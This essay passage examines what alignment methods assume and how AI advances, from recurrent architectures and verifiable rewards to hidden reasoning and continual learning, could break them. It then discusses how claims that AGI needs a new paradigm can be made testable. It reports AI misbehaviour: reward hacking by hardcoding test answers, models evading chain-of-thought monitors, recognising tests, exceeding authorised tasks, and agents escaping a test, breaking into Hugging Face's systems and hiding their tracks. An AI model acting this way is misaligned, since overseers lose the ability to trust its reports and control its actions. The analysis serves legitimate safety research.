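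He had an answer for people who think alignment methods depend entirely on the details of the AGI's design. Suppose every design needs its own alignment method, and the most likely design has probability p. A researcher's work is all useful if they know the design in advance, but only useful with probability p if they bet on the most likely one. Knowing in advance therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/p on average. With three candidate designs at 50%, 30% and 20%, that limit is 2. The arithmetic is right, but it only describes the average. In this example, a researcher who bet on the most likely design would have a 50% chance of having no working method when the AGI arrived.

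Christiano was also writing about the proposals of 2016. Developers now rely on methods that exploit particular features of language models, such as their tendency to reason in readable text.

### Listing what a method assumes

A researcher can check an advance for safety-relevant novelty in five steps:

1. Name the method and the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release a model.
2. List what has to be true for the method to support that decision, in terms that an experiment could show to be false.
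3. Find out why each assumption holds. The design of the network may guarantee it, training may happen to produce it, or people may simply not have seen it fail yet.
4. Ask which of those reasons the advance removes.
5. Run the method on the old and new systems with the same test, and record any loss.

The third step matters most. An assumption that the design guarantees will survive any amount of further training, but a habit may not.

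| Method | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People can tell a good output from a bad one | Outputs too long or technical for raters to check |
| Interpretability of activations | Researchers know where the model keeps information, and a concept looks much the same from one input to the next | A different kind of memory, or unfamiliar inputs |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Hard tasks require reasoning in text, and the text means what it appears to mean | Reasoning in hidden states, or training that rewards harmless-looking text |
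| Evaluation before release | The weights stay fixed after testing, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use | Learning after release, or a model that recognises tests |

The engineering size of a change says little about its effect on this table. The next table gives a case for each combination.

| | Small safety change | Large safety change |
|---|---|---|
| **Small engineering change** | Using one table of vectors for both input and output tokens | Rewarding checked results instead of human ratings; reasoning in hidden states |
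| **Large engineering change** | Replacing attention with a recurrent state | Learning after release |

### Carrying interpretability tools to recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three tools developed for Transformers on Mamba and RWKV, which use a fixed-size memory instead of full attention.

One tool was the steering vector. Researchers collect a model's activations on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that show the opposite, and compute

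v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

The researchers then add a multiple of the vector v to the model's activations while it runs. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a Transformer of similar size. Neither model's tendency to flatter users changed much.

The tuned lens, another of the tools, uses a learned linear map for each layer to show the model's provisional prediction of the next token. It worked on both kinds of network, and the predictions improved with depth. The one oddity was that in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the input token instead of a prediction. This happened because of a minor design choice: Mamba uses the same table of vectors to turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. A researcher who knows about the shared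 table can allow for this, so sharing the table is a small change in both senses.

For the last test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, and tested whether it could find the true answer to hard questions that mentioned Bob. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the Transformer. The probes failed on the same tasks in both models, averaging about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. An alarm designed to detect the Bob cases did slightly worse on Mamba than on the Transformer.

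Paulo and colleagues did not examine the mechanisms inside the networks, but later researchers did. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe an activation x as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

x ≈ Σ f(i) d(i),

where d(i) is the direction that stands for feature i, and nearly all the strengths f(i) are zero. For each feature of a small Transformer, they looked for the Mamba feature whose strength correlated with it best over a million tokens.

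| Comparison with the original Transformer | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same Transformer | 0.81 |
| A Transformer trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the feature match by only 0.02 more than changing the random start did. Mamba also had a counterpart to the induction head, although it often stored information about a token one position late. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no match, so a tool that depended on particular neurons would not have transferred. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also found no systematic difference in features, but calls the evidence preliminary.

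These results are encouraging, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the closest comparisons used models trained on the same text. The architectures may also differ less than they seem. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) shows that one can rewrite a Mamba layer as a form of attention, much as one can expand the state-space formula above into a weighted sum.

Mixture-of-experts models are still Transformers by nearly everyone's definition, but they cause more trouble for interpretability methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers often replace one activation with another and watch how the output changes. In these models, the replacement can also send the text to different experts in later layers, and the two effects are hard to separate. The number of possible paths is also enormous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro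 uses 6 of 384 experts per token, which gives about 4 trillion combinations in a single layer.

Many interpretability studies use the predicted next token as a sign of what the model will do, but a diffusion language model fills in several positions at once. Researchers have started to adapt their tools. For example, *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion models. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering vectors often work worse on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to derive them. A tool can therefore fail without any advance in AI, so researchers should measure how often it fails on existing architectures before they attribute a failure to a new one.

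### Rewarding results instead of ratings

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a modest step for engineers, since it applied known methods to an existing network, but it was a larger change for alignment. When developers trained chatbots on human ratings, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged. An automatic check can score the model's output without anyone reading it.

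Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and a checker tests the program on 20 lists. The model can write a real sorting program, or it can store the 20 answers and print them. Both programs pass, so training reinforces the cheat as strongly as it would an honest solution, even though a person who read the program would have marked it down. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The problem is worst on tasks that are too hard for the model. If it never solves a task honestly, it learns only from groups of attempts that contain a cheat. Training has then only made a certain trick more common, and whether the model goes on to pursue reward as a goal is a separate question.

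Human raters make mistakes too, and in mathematics a program that compares answers may be more reliable. The narrow assumption that failed was that someone who knows the task's purpose has judged the output. Developers can partly replace that person by reading the model's reasoning, because when a model exploits a flaw in a test, this is often explicit in its reasoning. Developers who do this depend more on the reasoning being readable.

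### Why written reasoning is readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, make the case for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that a model's reasoning may reveal what it is doing because the model may need to write its reasoning down on hard tasks and may tend to do so anyway on easier ones.

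Because of the Transformer's design, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can return from a late layer to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A network with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most 60 layers of calculation in a row without writing anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can carry out up to 60,000.

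This guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. People can understand the text because the model learned from human writing, but Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change. Large amounts of reinforcement learning might make the text drift from ordinary English. A penalty for long answers might teach the model to skip steps, and training the reasoning to look acceptable might teach it to leave out whatever looks bad. A length penalty is an auxiliary objective, and Christiano expected such details to matter little.

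A model that reasoned in its hidden states would not need to write its reasoning down. In one version, the network feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536 bits, and nobody can simply read it. An engineer might describe this change as removing a bottleneck, and it would take little new code, though getting such a model to train well may be difficult. But people who rely on reading the model's reasoning would no longer have text to read.

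A looped Transformer is an intermediate case. If 40 of a network's 60 layers run four times each, it can carry out 180 layers of calculation before it writes a token, instead of 60. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, called for an industry-wide standard.

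Companies also have a financial reason to move this way. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI has found that a fairly small model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Researchers can track part of this problem by measuring how well a model controls its reasoning. They might ask it a question about genetics and tell it not to use the word "chromosome" while it thinks. A model that can't follow such an instruction would probably also struggle to hide a plan. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was about 10,000 characters long. OpenAI welcomed this limitation in its announcement, *Reasoning models struggle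 to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

The reassurance lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's later figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control.

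OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from these adversarial tests, which show what a model can do when asked, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

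The same document claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A model can behave better even as its reasoning becomes harder to read. But if the flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, a less readable model would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra went beyond its authorised task and completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when testers explicitly stated what was off limits.

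In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al.). It found that models reason better without writing out their steps if they predict text better after pretraining, and that some architecture changes help too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The earlier study found that reinforcement learning reduced this control by more than a factor of ten, so the effect must depend on the details of the training. The measures are also imperfect, since in some tests models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

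The finding about pretraining matters most for Christiano's definition. Predicting text more accurately is a thoroughly prosaic improvement, yet it weakens the assumption that hard tasks require written reasoning. An alignment method that worked on an AGI's predecessors could therefore fail on the AGI even if it fully meets the no-new-insights criterion.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. The quantity they used is mutual information, which for reasoning R and output Y is

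I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | R) measures the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. When the method was tried on three models that had become harder to monitor in different ways, monitorability improved in all three. This is promising, but reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing why the model chose it. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, but it still puts direct pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues advise developers to be careful about.

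### Testing before release

A company that tests a model and then releases it assumes that users will get the model it tested. Suppose instead that the system keeps learning from its work, so that its weights change every day:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (change learned on day t).

The safety report describes θ(0), the model's weights before any updates. If the model updates daily and a full set of tests takes two weeks, every result is at least 14 updates old when it arrives. If each of 1,000 customers has a separate copy that learns from that customer's work, the company soon has 1,000 different models to test.

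Learning after release would be a large engineering change, because networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. It would affect most of the assumptions in the table. Ratings that people gave during training would become less and less informative about current behaviour, and a probe might stop working as the activations shifted. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would be less affected, as long as the model kept reasoning in readable text, because a monitor can read the reasoning as the model writes it.

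Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. A model can already learn from its prompt, and an agent that saves notes for itself can act differently next week with the same weights. Testers can partly deal with this by including long tasks and saved notes in their tests.

The other assumption, that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, has weakened without any such change. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of its safety documentation by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statements that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. He concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, but the same score is now weaker evidence of how a model will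 behave in use than it was before.

### What current systems reveal about AGI

Some people think that all this work has little bearing on AGI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, argues that the classic worry was always about systems that, like people, plan privately and steer events towards their goals. The language models of 2023 didn't seem to do this. The essay concludes that language models are not a route to AGI, whereas optimists concluded that AGI would be safer than people had feared. It argues that whatever keeps these models from scheming also keeps them from making great discoveries, so a change that enabled great discoveries would also enable scheming. A researcher might make such a change with a "tiny tweak" to the architecture, still think of the result as a language model, and keep trusting safety results that no longer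 apply.

One reader replied that AI needn't be smarter than people to transform research, since a system with human abilities that ran 100 times faster would be enough. Such a system might also do all its serious planning in text that people could read. He gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while still being unable to plan without writing. Another reader thought the chance was much higher, because developers prefer networks that compute in parallel, and these can do only limited computation before they write something. The first reader also expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, even if ordinary chatbots reveal little. The essay's author conceded that the title might be inaccurate, but maintained that AGI need not share the limits of current AI.

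Events since then have supported both sides. The essay predicted that language models would not develop agency at any scale if developers kept the training methods of the time. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks. The author could fairly answer that developers had changed the methods of 2023 by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, which supports the warning about changes that look small. But the incident undermines the claim that there is almost no relevant data, since these agents were built from language models and pursued a goal in ways their developers had not approved.

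Byrnes has a more specific reason for doubt: he expects AGI to come from a different paradigm, the brain-like AGI described in *Foom & Doom 2*. Language models get much of their behaviour by imitating human writing, and he thinks a system that learned mainly from reward would lack the decency they pick up that way. If he is right, the mostly good behaviour of current chatbots is not evidence that such a system would behave well, although a probe or monitor developed for chatbots might still work on it.

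The main reply is that researchers can test alignment methods as systems gradually become more capable. New technologies usually work badly before they work well, so even a new paradigm should produce weak systems to test on. If a method works on small and medium-sized systems, there is some reason to expect it to work on the next size up. The reply fails if the strongest systems need a method that nobody can try on weaker ones, or if a new paradigm goes from weak to strong before anyone has finished testing. Byrnes thinks such a rapid jump is likely.

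Even within one paradigm, the warning that an assumption is weakening can be short. OpenAI's measurements of control of written reasoning rose with each successive model, so someone could have seen the assumption weakening. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra on 3 September, so anyone who took the figure for Sol as the first warning had about two months to find another method.

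## Wording a claim so that it can be judged

As worded, the claim "AGI needs a new paradigm" can't turn out to be false. It includes no definition of AGI and no list of the methods that belong to the old paradigm, so if someone builds an AGI, a defender of the claim can always point to something new in the design. Several well-known researchers have made more specific claims of this kind. Most of these still leave out something needed to judge them, but the researchers could add it.

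### Five claims that something is missing

| Claim | Test | Assumed baseline | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun: training on text alone will never give human-level AI | Training data and objective | Models that learn only from text | A human-level model that learned only from text |
| Gary Marcus: AGI will combine deep learning with something else | Architecture | Neural networks alone | An AGI made only of neural networks |
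| Ilya Sutskever: current methods lack a principle of learning | New principle | Pretraining and reinforcement learning in November 2025 | Those methods produce a system that learns as well as a person |
| Demis Hassabis: AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs | New methods for missing abilities | Large models of early 2026 | An AGI that gets those abilities from known methods |
| AAAI survey: scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI | Any change besides scale | Whatever each respondent thought was current | A larger version of an early 2025 model becomes an AGI |

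In an interview covered in November 2026 by a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun supports his claim by comparing how much data language models and children take in. He says that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or 115 terabytes in total. So a small child has taken in as much data through vision as the largest language models get from text.

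This is a good reason to think that models could still learn a great deal from video, but a poor argument that text is inadequate, since the two totals are about equal and much of what the eye sends is repetitive. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any visual data. Leading models already learn from images as well as text, so if one of them became an AGI, that would not refute the claim about text alone. In July 2026, LeCun made the broader claim that large language models are useful but will not reach real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). To make that testable, he would have to say whether a language model that also learns from video still counts as a language model.

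The view attributed to Marcus, a cognitive scientist, comes from *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. To be judged, the view needs a rule for whether tools count as "something else". If a program that a language model writes and runs counts, an AGI that used a calculator would confirm his view. If it doesn't, the view is much easier to refute.

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people. Our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, which might explain why a teenager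 can learn to drive in ten hours, but they had no use for programming, and people learn that well too. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. He said he has ideas about the principle involved but couldn't discuss them.

Three days later Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The clarified claim is harder to test. Continued progress might have counted against a prediction that current methods would peter out, but it can't count against this one. Nobody can tell whether a future technique supplies the missing thing unless he says what it is. He could keep his idea secret and still make the claim testable by leaving a sealed, dated description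 with a third party.

Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is more open about what is missing. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. But these are abilities, and a developer might achieve one with an old method. For example, a model that saves notes and rereads them has a kind of memory, and it isn't clear whether Hassabis would call that a breakthrough.

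He has also proposed a threshold for AGI, the Einstein Test (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would show that the system had a remarkable ability, but not whether its builders had needed a new idea to create it. If the system failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from.

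In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone who thought that AGI needed only better training data and ordinary engineering could have answered "unlikely", because neither of those is scaling up. The result therefore does not show that a majority favoured a new paradigm. Two questions would have been clearer, one about larger versions of existing models and one about larger versions with the usual small improvements.

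### Alexander's tree and Lindy's law

Even if AGI does need a new paradigm, the paradigm might arrive soon. Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten by arranging the landmark discoveries behind language models as an evolutionary tree:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the Transformer and large language models
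- 2022: chatbots trained with human feedback
- 2024: written reasoning and inference-time compute

He then asks how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and today's language models will be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. In his view, even LeCun expects AGI to branch off only after 2010. The question is then how long researchers will take to make another advance as large as the Transformer, or deep learning itself.

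Alexander answers with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose a paradigm will last T years in total, and we happen to be looking at it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The paradigm outlasts age t if a/T is less than a/t, so

P(T > t) = a/t, for t ≥ a.

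This probability is 1/2 when t = 2a, so the median wait from now is a years. It is 3/4 when t = 4a/3, so the paradigm has a 25% chance of ending within a/3 years. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25th percentile of three. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives 16 and about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance of that size should put the chance that researchers will make it within three to five years at 25%.

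The result depends heavily on which advance one counts as the last new paradigm:

| Last new paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance of another within | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, dated to 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Deep learning, dated to AlexNet in 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 26% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
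| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Moving the date of deep learning by two years hardly changes the estimate, but counting reasoning models as a paradigm changes it a lot, because advances of that size are more common. Someone who uses the 71% figure is therefore predicting another advance like reasoning training, which may be much less than AGI needs.

The rule's derivation assumes that we are looking at a random moment, but people tend to discuss the end of a paradigm when they see signs of trouble or of a promising rival. The rule is also hard to test against history, because if someone had applied it every year to a past paradigm, its median would have been too short for the first half of the paradigm's life and too long for the second half, however long the paradigm lasted.

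The rule also leaves out most of Alexander's tree, which has a gap of 43 years before deep learning and one of seven years before the Transformer. He argues that the number of researchers grows as discoveries get harder, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. If so, a constant rate of discovery would be a more natural assumption, and the time since the last advance wouldn't affect the wait for the next one. With an average gap of m years, the 25th percentile of that wait is m × ln(4/3) and the median is m × ln 2. An average gap of nine years gives 2.6 and 6.2 years, close to Alexander's lower figure. The mean of the 43-year and seven-year gaps is 25 years, which gives 7.2 and 17.3 years.

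Lindy's law fails if AGI needs two advances in a row. Once researchers make the first, the new paradigm's age is zero, so the rule predicts another immediately. If advances instead arrive at a constant rate, with an average gap of nine years, the 25th percentile for the time to two advances is 8.7 years, more than three times as long as for one. The rule also doesn't predict that the next large advance will be one that AGI needs.

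Alexander expects faster progress than the rule predicts, and calls the rule a useful upper bound. But the rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the Transformer will take more than 27 years, so this bound is weak. He also argues that companies won't look hard for a new paradigm until scaling stops working, and that they will then need only a few months to try the proposals they already have. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Sutskever told Patel that the field has more companies than ideas, and if he is right, trying every existing proposal may not help.

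The three- and five-year figures are therefore rough guesses. Alexander's main conclusion is more secure, because it requires only that a new paradigm could plausibly arrive within a few years.

### A template for the claim

A claim that AGI needs something new should have the form "No system will do X by date D, at a cost below C, unless it uses something outside baseline B." A single system that does X with the methods in B, by the deadline and within the cost limit, then refutes it. The author should fill in these details before anyone knows the result:

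1. The baseline and its date, including whether a system may use tools, save notes or learn from another model's output.
2. One test of novelty, such as a new architecture, a new principle or a better scaling exponent.
3. A numerical threshold, a deadline and a cost limit.
4. The evidence that counts.
5. The judge, by name or by a method of choosing one.
6. What happens if different tests of novelty disagree. The simplest rule is that only the chosen test decides the claim, and the judge reports the others separately.
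7. What happens if the developer keeps the design secret. A public demonstration can show that a system passed the threshold, but if nobody can find out how it works, the verdict on its method should be "undecided".

Wording a claim so that it can be judged can be harder than it looks. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) put the chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. When readers pressed him for something that would change his mind, he eventually gave three examples. One was a system that matches current language models with 1/300 of the training data, or about 67 billion tokens if the current model uses 20 trillion. TsviBT immediately saw that a developer could meet this figure by training a small network on a large model's internal activations, then accuse him of changing the test when he objected. He could close that loophole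 by also counting the data used to train the large model.

He also doubts that people should have to make such claims precise, since they rely all the time on judgments they can't define, such as whether a defendant intended a crime. This is a fair point, but courts settle beforehand who will decide and what evidence they may hear. A claim can leave a word like "understands" undefined if both sides trust the judge.

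Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* shows what happens without these details. Traders choose between four answers, ranging from "transformers scale the best" to "a paradigm shift is needed", but the resolution criteria, which an AI system wrote, describe a yes-or-no question. The criteria depend on "credible evidence" and on statements by leading researchers, and they name no judge. If an AGI used a Transformer with a new kind of memory, supporters of two or three answers could claim to have won. The term "Transformer-like" causes a similar problem in the Frankle–Rush wager.

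### A system that learns from use in 2028

Continual learning is a good example, because many people think it is what current systems lack, but few agree on what it means. In the comments on Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten, one reader defined a continual learner as a model that keeps updating its weights on data it sees after release. A model could meet that definition while learning almost nothing. Another reader pointed out that a system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five or ten, and would be useless at work.

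Unconfirmed reports in August 2026 make the difference important. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes a model from Sutskever's company that apparently updates its weights while it reads a document. Such a model would satisfy the first reader's definition even if it learned no better than existing models.

A sceptic could write the following claim on 31 December 2026:

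By 31 December 2028, no AI system will learn new office jobs from experience as well as human beginners do, unless it uses a learning principle that is not in the baseline.

- Baseline, 31 December 2026: neural networks that learn by gradient descent from text, images, rewards or corrections, before or after release. They may use tools, save notes and repeat old training examples to avoid forgetting. If a system learns from another model's output, that model's methods count as part of the system's own.
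- Test: whether the system acquires and keeps new skills by a principle that nobody had published for this purpose by the baseline date. A new combination of baseline methods does not count.
- Threshold: testers invent 20 office jobs, with software and rules that no system has seen. The system and a group of human beginners each get 100 hours of work on every job, with the same feedback. The system must match the median beginner in at least 15 jobs, and its score on a fixed set of older tests may fall by no more than two percentage points. It may cost up to ten times the beginners' wages.
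- Evidence: results from independent testers, the developer's technical report, and experiments that remove or replace parts of the system. Press statements do not count.
- Judge: a panel of three. Each side chooses one member, and those two choose the third.
- Conflicts: only the test of principle decides the claim.
- Secret designs: if the panel can't find out how a successful system works by 30 June 2029, and no other system has refuted the claim, the verdict is "undecided".

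Now suppose a company releases a system in March 2028 that matches the beginners in 17 jobs and loses one point on the older tests. According to the technical report, the system takes notes during the day, and each night gradient descent updates a small set of extra weights using the day's work and some old training examples. The independent testers confirm this, and find that without the nightly updates the system matches the beginners in only five jobs. All these methods are in the baseline, so the claim is false. An alignment researcher would still have good reason to worry, because the system's weights now change after its safety tests, and the panel should report that too.

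In another hypothetical case, the system gets the same scores, but its report describes a new principle for deciding which connections to change and which to protect. The panel searches the literature and finds that nobody had published the principle for this purpose by the end of 2026. When the testers replace it with nightly gradient descent and ten times as much compute, the system passes only six jobs and forgets much of what it knew. No system that uses only baseline methods passes by the deadline, so the claim is true as worded. These results are good evidence that the principle was needed, but not proof, since the testers may have tuned the replacement badly.

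The claim would also be true if no system of any kind passed by the deadline. That outcome would support the sceptic much less, because developers might just have needed another year.

### Common errors

People can still defend a failed claim by changing the test after the result is known. Under the first set of facts, the sceptic might say that a model whose weights change after release is obviously a new paradigm. Under the second, an enthusiast might say that the system is still a neural network, so nothing fundamental has changed. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither uses the agreed test.

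Someone can consistently believe both that a breakthrough is missing and that AGI is near, so it is also an error to infer "far away" from "not this architecture". Sutskever thinks that current methods lack something important, yet he expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Hassabis has said that AGI may need another breakthrough or two. In December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide, and in October 2026 he expected it within two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Both men have a stake in AI companies, so readers may want to discount their dates.

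The opposite error is to treat "no new insight needed" as "no new work needed". Under the first set of facts, the company used only known methods, but its engineers still had to find a combination that worked and make it reliable. Alexander's advice to forecast AI by extrapolating the progress of language models likewise assumes that engineers will keep improving them.
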